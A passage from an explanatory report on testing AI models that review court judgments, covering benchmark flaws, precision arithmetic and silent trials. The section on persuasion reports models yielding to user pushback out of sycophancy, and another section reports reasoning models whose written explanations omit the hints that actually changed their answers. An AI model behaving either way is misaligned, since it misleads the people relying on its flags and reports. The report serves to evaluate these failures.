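In the input experiment, giving the model the text of the law along with the judgment made detection slightly worse, whether the reasons were correct or faulty. Li and colleagues suggest that the legal text added noise. It averages 558 Chinese characters per case, which is longer than the facts.

Another explanation is that the model received the wrong statutes. Li and colleagues gave it the articles that the judgment cited. In the altered fraud case, these include the article on ordinary fraud, which supports the faulty reasoning, but not Article 224 on contract fraud, which would show the error.

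The result provides little evidence about systems that search for the law that might apply to the facts. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2026) found that retrieval, in which software looks up relevant material and passes it to the model, improved legal reasoning overall. A fairer test of statutes on AR-Bench would give the model the articles on both kinds of fraud and let it choose between them.

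### Signs of editing in the altered judgments

A model can sometimes recognise an altered judgment without finding the legal error. For example, the fine for selling fake invoices went from 50,000 yuan to 9,077 yuan, and the bank employee's fine went from 160,000 yuan to 432,171 yuan. Judges tend to choose round numbers, so such precise amounts suggest that the fines were altered.

Deleting sentencing factors also left broken sentences. In the bank employee's case, the altered reasons break off after the statement that she colluded with others "and should". In the money-laundering case, the words about surrender are gone, but a stray phrase about the defendant's criminal conduct remains. Translation into English may exaggerate the problem, but the missing words would probably be noticeable in Chinese too.

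Copying from another case leaves a different kind of clue, because the copied text may not fit the new case. The altered order in the taxi driver's case revokes an earlier probation and adds an eleven-month prison term, neither of which is in the original. As a result, the driver has to serve eleven months, a month longer than when the court convicted him of both crimes. The altered fraud judgment cites Article 25, which deals with crimes that people commit together, although the facts describe no obvious accomplice.

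These details could explain why faulty reasons helped Qwen3-Max more than no reasons did. A judge who makes a real mistake still writes about the right defendant, in complete sentences, and rarely invents a period of probation. The accuracy of 94.6% may therefore overstate how well a model would detect faulty reasons in real judgments.

Researchers could measure how much models rely on signs of editing by making harmless edits to correct judgments. For example, they could replace the reasons with ones from a similar case that led to the same correct charge, or change a fine to an odd but lawful sum. If the models flagged these judgments much more often than unedited ones, they would be detecting the editing and not errors.

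### When the correct version may be wrong

AR-Bench treats every original judgment as correct. The team corrected labels and removed duplicates, but does not describe any legal review of the courts' decisions. Some of the 1,542 unaltered judgments may contain real errors, and a model that found one would lose marks for it.

The fraud case shows how this could happen. The supposedly correct judgment convicts the man of contract fraud under Article 244. In China Daily's text of the law, Article 244 is about forcing people to work and contract fraud is in Article 224, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The court could have made the mistake, or someone could have introduced it later while extracting, copying or translating the data.

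If the court made the mistake, the judgment has a real citation error that fits the definition of an error in the models' instructions. A model could reasonably flag it, but the scoring would count that flag as a false positive.

If the mistake is in the data, it could also have affected the experiment with statutes. The team collected the text of each article by its number, so a model reviewing this fraud case might have received the law on forced labour. One wrong number in a published example does not show how common such mistakes are, but a program could look for them by checking whether each cited article matches the charge.

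The charge is also somewhat debatable. The law lists contract fraud among the crimes that disrupt market order. A defence lawyer could argue that selling a plot to one person and borrowing from others was ordinary fraud with little connection to the market. The original court disagreed, and it may well have been right, but the supposedly wrong version is not absurd. Independent lawyers would have to review a random sample of the 2,971 supposedly wrong charges, without knowing which version came from the court, to estimate how many are definitely wrong.

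### People and Qwen3-Max on 150 judgments

Li and colleagues also gave people 150 judgments, with the same information the models received, and compared their results with Qwen3-Max's. All scores are macro-F1.

| Task | People | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Classification | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Correction | 70.1 | 53.8 |

The detection scores may be close to the maximum, although they look very poor compared with the 50 or so that random guessing would score on an even mix of judgments. If all 150 judgments were wrong, the half of the average for recognising correct judgments would be zero, so a nearly perfect checker would score just under 50.

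The numbers fit this explanation closely. If the people flagged 147 of 150 wrong judgments, their sensitivity would be 98% and 100% of their flags would be right. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, would be 99.0 for the wrong judgments and zero for the correct ones, averaging 49.5. If Qwen3-Max flagged 141, its average would be 48.5. A random sample from the whole collection would have included about 27 correct judgments, so the team probably drew this sample only from the altered judgments.

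If this inference is right, the numbers of faulty judgments that people and Qwen3-Max detected differed by only about six. The comparison also would not show how often either would wrongly flag a correct judgment, because all the judgments were faulty.

The gap of about 16 points in correction is more convincing. Li and colleagues conclude that people are substantially better than the models, and their figures support this for correction. But they call the people "annotators", the same word they use for the three students who planted the errors. If these were the same people, they already knew what kinds of error to expect. Experienced prosecutors who had not seen the benchmark would be a better comparison.

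### Newer models and real appeals

AR-Bench's scores are about a year old, and no one seems to have published a run with the models of late 2026. The closest newer test is the court experiment by Xie and colleagues. They asked models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to act as the judge in 120 US Supreme Court cases. They put a false statement about the history of the case, such as what the lower court had decided, into one side's argument. The model could also read the official record, which was still correct.

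Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the false statement as true, which is encouraging. The models did not necessarily detect the error in the other 97.1%, because a ruling that never mentioned the point also counted as avoiding the mistake. The test also resembles the easier version of the fraud case, since the record directly contradicts the error. It does not show whether a newer model would do just as well when faulty reasons support a wrong order.

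Testing models on real appeals avoids the problem of planted errors. In *AppealCase*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) matched 10,000 Chinese civil judgments with the appeal decisions that followed, half of which changed the original result. They gave 20 models the first judgment and the appellant's claims, and asked them to predict whether the appeal court would change the judgment and, if so, whether the reason would be an error of fact or of law.

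None of the 20 models averaged 50 or more on the F1 measure. Evidence that the first court did not have was only part of the difficulty, because the models did no better on the 5,481 appeals without it. The best score on those appeals was 44.6, compared with 57.4 on the 4,519 appeals with new information, where the models could read the appeal court's account of the facts.

These scores are not directly comparable with AR-Bench's. The cases are civil, the models are older, and the task requires predicting the reason for a change as well as the change itself. An appeal court may also change a judgment that another panel would have upheld. Still, the low scores are a reason to doubt that a model with 92% accuracy on planted errors would find nearly as many of the errors judges actually make.

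A better test would use criminal judgments that a higher court corrected because the first court misapplied the law to undisputed facts. It would also include judgments that were upheld after a full appeal, and the reviewing model would see only the first court's judgment. *AppellateGen* shows that much of the necessary labelling is possible. It links 7,351 first judgments to their appeals, and records any new facts and the appeal court's reasons for changing the result. With similar labels for criminal cases, researchers could repeat the experiment on reasoning that a judge wrote for the case and believed was right.

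## How the reviewing model itself goes wrong

A score such as Qwen3-Max's 92% on planted errors measures how often a reviewing model is right, but not what misleads it when it is wrong. Researchers have studied several causes of error separately, mostly by asking models to decide cases or mark legal writing. Their results can't be used directly as error rates for reviewing judgments, but a court can use their methods. Most of these methods involve changing something in the text and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should.

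### Good prose and bad law

In Poland, the National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it must pass a multiple-choice test and write a ruling on a practice case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. All three date from 2025, and the leading developers have since replaced theirs several times.

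The models wrote their rulings after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limit and without corrections from the researchers. Unlike the candidates, they could search statutes, commentary and past rulings. The exam's official committee then marked their work.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark the same rulings. Researchers often use one model to mark another's work because human marking is slow and expensive. A model that reviews a judge's work does a similar job.

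| Ruling written by | Committee's total, out of 100 | GPT-4o's total, out of 100 | Committee's marks for legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o's marks for legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

With a pass mark of 50, the committee failed all three rulings, while GPT-4o's marks would have passed them all. GPT-4o also gave all three similar marks. Bielik's ruling was dated before the appeal it decided, and it allocated the costs wrongly. GPT-4o had the correct allocation in its instructions and still gave the ruling 85.

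The two sets of marks were much closer on language, where the committee gave the two larger models 7 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave them 8. According to Karp and colleagues, the rulings looked professional at first glance, even to the committee. On a closer reading, it found articles that did not exist, real articles applied to the wrong points and, in GPT-4.1's ruling, a legal problem that the case did not contain.

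GPT-4o probably gave some of its marks for good prose, but the experiment cannot show how many, because nobody tested the same legal reasoning in worse prose. The experiment also covers only one practice case and one AI marker. The committee knew that AI had written the rulings and may have marked them more harshly as a result, although its members denied doing so.

A model that is swayed by writing style would miss errors in well-written judgments and might wrongly flag clumsy ones. To test for this, a court can take judgments with known errors and have someone rewrite them in rougher prose without changing the law or the facts. It can also have correct but badly written judgments rewritten in better prose. If the model's answers change, it is responding to the style.

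Asking narrower questions may reduce the problem. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 was correct on formal details, such as the filing date and the fee, about 98% of the time. A reviewing model could likewise be asked which article applies and which fact meets each of the article's conditions. A person can check those answers more easily than an overall opinion of the judgment.

### Swayed by a persuasive argument

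A judgment's reasons are an argument for its order, so a reviewing model has to be able to reject a persuasive argument for a wrong result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how easily arguments sway a model. It used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The Irish Times covered the study in *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026).

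Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. The researchers then tested 20 AI "judges", some of which were the same model set to reason for different lengths of time. Each judge read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates, then decided which side should win.

Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each should have won about half the time if only the case mattered. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from an even split, which is 25 percentage points if one advocate beats another in 75 of 100 trials. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

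Further tests changed the order of the arguments or gave the judge only one side. The table shows results for five of the 20 judges.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Result changed when the order was reversed | Answer changed after a one-sided argument | Answer changed when the same argument came as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three tests) | 61% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
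| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The win rates alone do not prove that the models judged badly, because a judge has to be open to argument and these cases had no agreed answer. The content of the arguments also had some effect on which side won. When an advocate model competed against itself, the version given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, although the differences were mostly small.

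Yet the AI judges also seem to have responded to something that lawyers did not value. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither of the two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments ranked them lowest. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the pairs, so their rankings are a rough guide at best.

The stronger advocate can also have a low win rate because the model is bad at telling the arguments apart, which is a worse problem. This is probably true of GPT-5 nano, which looks hard to persuade in the first column but changed its decision in 58% of trials when the arguments came in the opposite order.

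Some of the changes in the order test may be ordinary inconsistency. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases, which is more than the 11% that changed with the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in at most about 6% of cases. The 18% of its cases that changed in the order test therefore probably reflect the order.

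The one-sided test most closely resembles reviewing a judgment. A judge model first decided the case from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received the same material with an argument for the opposite result, much as a reviewing model receives the facts with the court's reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 93%. A reviewing model as easily swayed as Qwen3-32B might accept almost any well-argued judgment.

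The last column gives results for when the model could see its own first answer and the argument came as a user's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way five times as often under these conditions. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Sycophancy would be a particular risk in draft checks, because a judge who disagrees with a correct flag may argue with the model and get it to withdraw the flag.

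A court can test whether the order of the parties' arguments affects the model's answers by running the original order twice and the reversed order once. If the answers change more often when the order is reversed than when it is repeated, the order is affecting them. The court can also dispute some of the model's correct flags with weak arguments to see how easily it withdraws them.

### Following the law more strictly than judges do

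Other experiments make models look more reliable than human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A military commander was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes. The materials varied in whether he seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and in whether an earlier decision supported upholding or overturning the conviction. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

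Precedent affected GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy for the commander did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. When the commander was sympathetic but precedent supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges did so only about 40% of the time.

The published results imply that GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs in which precedent favoured overturning it. The precedent was not binding, so these rulings were not necessarily wrong, but Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned towards upholding convictions. A model with this tendency would miss errors in post-judgment review.

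Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), had a clearer result. It used a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in losses such as pain and scarring. Under Kansas law she could recover only $250,000 of this, while Nebraska law had no limit. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the answer they considered correct in all 200 runs, and so did Gemini 3 Pro when the researchers repeated the test with it. The human judges gave that answer 52% of the time.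 Posner and Saran found no invented authorities or logical errors in GPT-5's explanations.

This seems hard to reconcile with the Polish exam. Newer models explain part of the difference, because GPT-4.1, which wrote the best of the three Polish rulings, followed the law in only 50% of its runs on the accident case. But GPT-4o, which is older, followed it in 90% and still gave Bielik's ruling 85, so the difference between the tasks must explain some of it too.

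In the accident case, the model received both sides' arguments and the full text of every authority they cited, and chose between two answers. In Poland, the models had to find the law themselves, with a search that sometimes returned similarly worded passages from unrelated statutes. They then had to write a whole ruling, including deadlines, fees and costs, and the committee gave more weight to the reasoning than to the result. Claude's ruling reached a largely correct result but scored only 30.

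Reviewing a judgment falls between these tasks. The model has the facts and the court's reasons, but it may not have the relevant law. In the altered fraud case from AR-Bench, for instance, the judgment did not cite the article on contract fraud. Results from the accident case therefore apply better to a system that gives the model the competing rules than to one that gives it only the law the court cited.

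A strict reviewer is useful when the law gives a definite answer. The human judges limited the passenger's damages in 31% of cases, although the law as the experimenters understood it required this in 46%. The judges may have thought it unjust to deny full compensation to someone with serious injuries. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, ignoring the limit for that reason is an error, and a strict reviewer should flag it.

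South Dakota's test is more flexible, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allows only one answer. One judge applied Kansas law, even though both people had lived in Nebraska, because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place in Kansas. GPT-5 never decided such a case that way. A reviewing model as strict as GPT-5 would probably flag this judge's decision, although an appeal court might well accept it.

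When a legal test is flexible, the reviewing model should decide whether a reasonable judge could have reached the result, instead of deciding the case afresh. A court can check this by giving the model unusual decisions that survived an appeal, such as the restriction order in Gordon's case. If the model calls many of them wrong, it is treating its own preferred answer as the only lawful one.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

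A reviewing model's explanation for flagging a judgment may not describe what led to the flag. Researchers test this by changing one detail in the judgment and comparing the effect on the model's decision with the explanation. If the change alters the decision but the detail isn't in the explanation, the explanation has left out a real cause.

In the war crimes case, whether the commander was sympathetic affected the human judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. A model that reads only a court's reasons could not detect such an influence.

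In a different version of the test, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared. Even so, 89% of its explanations referred to precedent. A reader would have thought that precedent was guiding the decisions when it no longer made a measurable difference.

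In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The questions were not about court judgments, and both models are now old. Newer models may do better or worse, so a court would have to test the one it plans to use.

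A model's explanation sometimes contradicts its answer. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally argued for one party and then named the other as the winner, but they did not count how often this happened in their 24,000 trials. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o's explanations always supported its decisions, while three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite decision. Such agreement is useful, but it shows only consistency, because a model can write a good justification for a decision it reached for other reasons.

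A persuasive explanation does not show that a flag is correct. The person who receives the flag still has to check the facts and law the explanation relies on. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that an explanation can make people more willing to accept an AI-assisted ruling. If the explanation identifies a real error, the flag is useful whatever led the model to raise it.

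A court can test the model's explanation for a flag by correcting the problem it describes. Suppose the model flags a money laundering sentence, and its stated reason is that the judge ignored the defendant's voluntary surrender. Someone adds a proper discussion of the surrender, adjusts the sentence to match, and runs the model again. If the flag remains and the model now gives a different reason, the omission may not have triggered the original flag. The judgment could also have had two errors, so the model should list all its reasons before the first correction.

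### Guessing when information is missing

A reviewing model will sometimes lack the information it needs to decide whether a judgment is wrong. It should then decline to answer, but many models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measures this with factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra did not give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and declined to answer the other 41%.

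The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October 2026, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences would mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is large. The test does not cover legal review. It also leaves out how many questions each model got right, and a model that rarely guesses may know less.

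A model reviewing judgments could guess by flagging one based on a rule that does not exist, or by passing one as correct without knowing whether it is. Allowing only "true" or "false" as answers, as AR-Bench does for error detection, forces the model to guess when it cannot tell. Karp and colleagues avoided this in their software by adding a category for complaints that the available facts could not settle.

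A court can test whether the model guesses by removing a necessary fact from some judgments. If the legal range for a fine depends on the sum involved and the judgment no longer gives that sum, the model should report that it cannot check the fine, and any other answer is a guess, even if correct.

### Different answers to the same question

A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong when asked again. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question.

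This test did not involve legal review either, and it may exaggerate the problem for text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model reviewing a judgment seldom needs to interpret a picture. But models can also be inconsistent on legal questions. When Suttle and Lillis repeatedly showed models the same case facts without any arguments, the models gave their most common answer between 71% and 97% of the time. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal disputes, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation.

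The model might flag a judgment on one run and not on the next. If the court runs it only once, chance will partly decide which judgments a person looks at. The simplest test is to run the same judgments through the model several times, with the same instructions, and count how many receive different answers. The court can then make changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the parties' names, and count again.

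The court also has to decide what to do when the runs disagree. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of flagging a certain error in each run, and the runs are independent. Over three runs, it has a 73% chance of flagging the error every time and a 99.9% chance of flagging it at least once. If it also has a 10% chance of flagging a correct judgment in each run, acting on any single flag would raise the chance of a false flag to 27%. If the court acted only when at least two of the three runs raised a flag, it would catch the error 97% of the time and act on a false flag about 3% of the time.

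Real runs of the same model are not independent, so repetition will help less than this, and it won't help at all with a mistake the model makes every time. In every run of the accident case, GPT-4.1 chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was wrong under Wyoming's rule.

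## Testing a system and counting its false flags

The tests in the previous section can show what misleads a reviewing model. Before using the model, a court also needs to know how many wrong judgments the model will find and how many correct ones it will flag by mistake. To measure this, the court needs a test set of judgments that people have already sorted into wrong and correct.

### Collecting wrong judgments

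The quickest way to get wrong judgments for testing is to plant errors in real ones, as Li and colleagues did for AR-Bench. The testers then know what is wrong with each judgment and can make as many examples of a rare error as they need. But they will plant only the errors they can think of, and the model may detect the editing instead of the legal mistake.

Judgments that a higher court has reversed contain real errors, but the model may have no way to find them. Cui (2025), a reporter for a Chinese prosecutors' newspaper, describes the case of Ma Yulin, whom prosecutors charged with murder and robbery after a woman's death in 2015. The first court found only that he had dressed as a woman and used the victim's bank card to take her money, and sentenced him to ten years for theft. Prosecutors challenged the decision up to the national office, and in December 2024 a higher court convicted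 him of robbery and gave him a suspended death sentence.

Before protesting, the national prosecutors read the whole file, interviewed investigators and a forensic doctor, questioned Ma and visited the place where the body had been buried. A model given only the first judgment would have had only a theft and a sentence for theft to check. The team should therefore record why the higher court changed each judgment, and score errors separately when the material given to the model does not reveal them.

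Reversed judgments also come only from cases that someone challenged, and most defendants in China do not challenge theirs. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Work Report* (2026), 84.8% of suspects in 2025 accepted guilt and punishment before trial. The acceptance rate for first judgments in those cases was 96.9%, compared with 63.5% in other cases. Someone who has agreed to plead guilty to the wrong charge will rarely appeal, so a test set made of reversals will contain few such cases. Appeals are also rare in civil and commercial cases, where *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件* (Feng, 2026) reports a rate of 2.88%.

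A Chinese court may not increase the punishment if only the defence appealed, so reversals from those appeals will include hardly any sentences that were too light. The team would have to add judgments that prosecutors protested.

### Collecting correct judgments

It is harder to be sure that a judgment is correct, and the fact that nobody has overturned it is weak evidence. The prosecutors' work report describes a case from 2004, when a court convicted a man named Che and two others in connection with the rape and murder of a girl. They kept petitioning, and DNA on the evidence turned out to belong to someone else. The national prosecutors' office protested the convictions in June 2024, and a court acquitted all three in September 2025. A 2023 test set that treated every standing judgment as correct would have mislabelled this one.

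Judgments that a higher court upheld after a full review are a better source. Those that prosecutors protested without success would be the hardest test of specificity, because each one looked wrong to a prosecutor. Chinese courts decided 4,713 criminal protests in 2025 and left the judgment unchanged in up to 1,360 of them. The team should also include ordinary judgments that independent lawyers have read and found correct, because most of a court's judgments are ordinary.

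Taking the labels from official records would save time, but even a few mistakes in the records can ruin the test. Chang (2026) reports that Chinese prosecutors' case data was 96.6% accurate at the end of 2025, after a check of nearly 3.8 million items. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 judgments in a test set are wrong, and 3.4% of the labels are mistaken. About 526 judgments would then be labeled wrong, but only 193 of those would be real errors. A perfect system would flag the 200 real errors, yet it would appear to have found only 37% of the 526 judgments labeled wrong.

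Published judgments pose a further problem because the model may have been trained on them. Chinese courts put nearly 11 million judgments online in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's *Work Report* (2026). The model may have memorized the right charge from the original version of an altered judgment, or learned from an appeal decision that the first judgment was reversed.

A team can check whether a model is relying on memory of published judgments by comparing its results on older published judgments with its results on unpublished ones, or on ones that courts issued after the model's training ended. A sharp drop on the second group suggests that memory improved the results on the first, although the cases in the second group might also be harder. Li and colleagues add that courts publish selectively, and that practice varies by region and level of court. New published judgments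 may therefore differ from a court's ordinary work.

The team must also decide how to score a missing answer. In AR-Bench's classification task, Li and colleagues left out any answer that the scoring software could not read. This excluded about 12% of the answers from one model, GLM-4.6. Its published accuracy of 92% would be about 80% if those answers counted as mistakes.

### Calculating precision

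Suppose a court uses a system to check 10,000 judgments, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. If the system has 90% sensitivity, it flags 180 of the wrong judgments and misses 20. If its specificity is also 90%, it flags 10% of the 9,800 correct judgments, which is 980. The court receives 1,160 flags, of which only 180 point to a real error, so the precision is 180 ÷ 1,160, or 15.5%.

The same calculation works for any system:

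precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of checked judgments that are wrong. The first part of the formula gives the real errors the system flags, and the last part adds the false flags. The 90% figures are illustrative but close to the 89.8% that Qwen3-Max averaged across the two measures in AR-Bench.

The next table shows what happens when the base rate or the specificity changes. Sensitivity stays at 90%, and a lawyer spends 30 minutes on each flag.

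| Base rate | Specificity | Errors found | Errors missed | False flags | Precision | Reading time | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 180 | 20 | 980 | 15.5% | 580 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 0.5% | 90% | 45 | 5 | 995 | 4.3% | 520 hours | 11.6 hours |
| 2% | 99% | 180 | 20 | 98 | 65% | 139 hours | 0.8 hours |

When errors are rare, improving specificity helps precision much more than improving sensitivity. If the system in the first row found all 200 errors, its precision would rise only to 17%, because the 980 false flags would remain. Raising its specificity to 99% would remove 882 of those false flags.

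This can change which model a court should choose. Based on AR-Bench's published scores, Kimi-K2-Thinking would find about seven more errors than Qwen3-Max in these 10,000 judgments but raise about 1,430 more false flags.

A system with a precision of 15.5% can still be useful. A lawyer who read all 10,000 judgments at the same speed would need 5,000 hours to find the 200 errors, or 25 hours for each one. Reading only the flagged judgments takes 3.2 hours for each error found. But most courts have nobody reading every judgment now, so for them the 580 hours would be new work, more than 14 weeks for one full-time lawyer.

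Chinese courts concluded about 1.56 million criminal cases at all levels in 2025. If each produced one judgment and the system flagged the same share as in the first row, prosecutors would get about 180,000 flags and need 90,000 hours to read them, at thirty minutes each. They filed 5,778 criminal protests in 2025. A difficult flag may take far longer than thirty minutes, as reviewing the evidence in a case like Ma's would.

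### How many judgments the test needs

A small test can give a misleading estimate of precision. Suppose a system flags 10 of 1,000 correct judgments, for a measured specificity of 99%. With a sample that size, the true specificity could easily be anywhere from 98.2% to 99.5%. At a base rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, precision could then be anywhere from 50% to 79%. The team needs several thousand correct judgments to narrow this range much.

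How precisely a test measures sensitivity depends on the number of wrong judgments in it. If a system finds 45 out of 50, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Fifty examples of each important type of error would therefore be a modest target, and planting errors in judgments may be the only way to reach that number for rare types.

### What reversal and protest rates measure

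The formula also needs a base rate, and official statistics seem an obvious source. In the table below, the 2025 figures for China come from the two work reports, and the 2020 figures come from *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making*. The Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts, publishes figures for Taiwan's Supreme Court, and the older High Court figures come from its *Criminal Cases Terminated by the High Courts and Their Branches*. An American example comes from the Georgia Court of Appeals' *2025 Direct Appeals by Disposition Method*.

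| Cases | Year | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal protests in China | 2025 | 4,713 decided | Courts changed the judgment or sent the case back in 71.1% |
| Protests of all kinds in China | 2025 | 8,728 heard | Courts changed the judgment in 3,992, or 46% |
| First-instance criminal cases in China | 2020 | 1.12 million | About 11% had a second trial and about 2% went back for retrial |
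| Criminal cases on appeal in Taiwan's High Courts | 2014 | 17,116 | The courts revoked all or part of the judgment in 32% |
| Criminal appeals in Taiwan's Supreme Court | 2024 | 5,527 | The court sent 7.1% back |
| Direct criminal appeals in Georgia's Court of Appeals | 2025 | 790 | The court reversed, vacated or sent back 121, or 15% |

These rates differ so much partly because they count different things. The 71.1% covers only criminal judgments in which prosecutors had already found what they considered a definite error. According to Cui, prosecutors also concentrate on clearly wrong convictions and seriously unbalanced sentences. The 46% includes civil and administrative cases but leaves out cases that the courts sent back.

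Dividing the roughly 3,350 successful criminal protests by all 1.56 million criminal cases gives about 0.2%. That is not the true error rate either, because it leaves out successful appeals by defendants and errors nobody challenged.

Even one court's figures for one year can give several rates. Georgia's court reversed 52 of the 790 criminal appeals, or 7%. Including the judgments it vacated or sent back raises the rate to 15%, and excluding dismissed, transferred or withdrawn appeals raises it to 21%.

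Rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of judgments. Taiwan's Supreme Court sent back 10.2% of criminal appeals in 2019, 14.4% in 2020 and 7.1% in 2024. A change in the law, or in the kinds of cases people appealed, could have caused these swings. The quality of the lower courts' judgments is unlikely to have changed so much in that time.

A higher court may change a judgment that was correct when the first judge wrote it, for example because the defendant has since compensated the victim. It may also uphold a wrong judgment, out of deference or because it makes the same mistake.

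Corrections of judgments that have already taken effect are rarer still. Taiwan's Supreme Court concluded only 223 extraordinary appeals in 2025, according to another table from the Judicial Yuan. An extraordinary appeal is the nearest counterpart to a Chinese protest against a judgment in effect. The table does not give the success rate of these appeals.

In China, the number of people acquitted on retrial because of a wrongful conviction fell from 116 in 2021 to 39 in 2025. The Supreme People's Court presents this fall, and a drop in all acquittals, as evidence that the justice system is working better. Caixin Global treats falling acquittals as a cause for alarm in the headline of *Why China's Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026). Zhu (2026) notes in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* that Chinese academics and defence lawyers are discussing the low number of people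 acquitted, 294 in 2025.

Criminal petitions fell by only 13% over the same period, from 30,000 to 26,000, while acquittals on retrial fell by two-thirds. These statistics cannot show whether courts are making fewer serious mistakes or correcting a smaller share of them.

A court could estimate its base rate of errors by having independent lawyers read a random sample of its judgments, including ones that nobody appealed. If they found 20 errors in 1,000 judgments, the true rate would probably be between 1.2% and 3.1%. A system with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a precision between about 10% and 22% at those rates. This range is wide, but it applies to the court's own cases. At 30 minutes per judgment, reading the sample would take about 500 hours. The lawyers would miss errors that only the evidence could reveal.

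### A trial without effect on cases

The next step is a silent trial, in which the system reads a court's new judgments but nobody working on the cases sees its flags. Shanghai's trial runs are different because judges receive the warnings and may change their judgments in response.

Before the test, the team sets and writes down the version of the model, its instructions, the rule for raising a flag and what will count as an error. These stay the same throughout the test, so that the team can't keep adjusting them until the results look good. The system then runs for, say, three months and stores its flags where only the team can see them.

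Afterwards, two lawyers independently read all the flagged judgments, mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones. They should not know which judgments were flagged, because they would look harder for something wrong in those. A third lawyer settles any disagreements. The team can then calculate precision without assuming a base rate, and measure how long the reading took.

A silent trial is much worse at measuring how many errors the system misses. In the first example, the 8,840 unflagged judgments contain only 20 errors. A sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. Finding none would still be consistent with more than 50 missed errors across all the unflagged judgments, so a team could not conclude that the system catches everything. The team should therefore use the test set to estimate sensitivity and the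 silent trial to estimate precision and workload.

For draft checks, the team can also compare the flags with the issued judgments to count the errors that judges fix on their own, which a test on finished judgments cannot measure. If the system flags 40 real errors in drafts and judges correct 30 of them without seeing the flags, the system would have helped with only the other 10.

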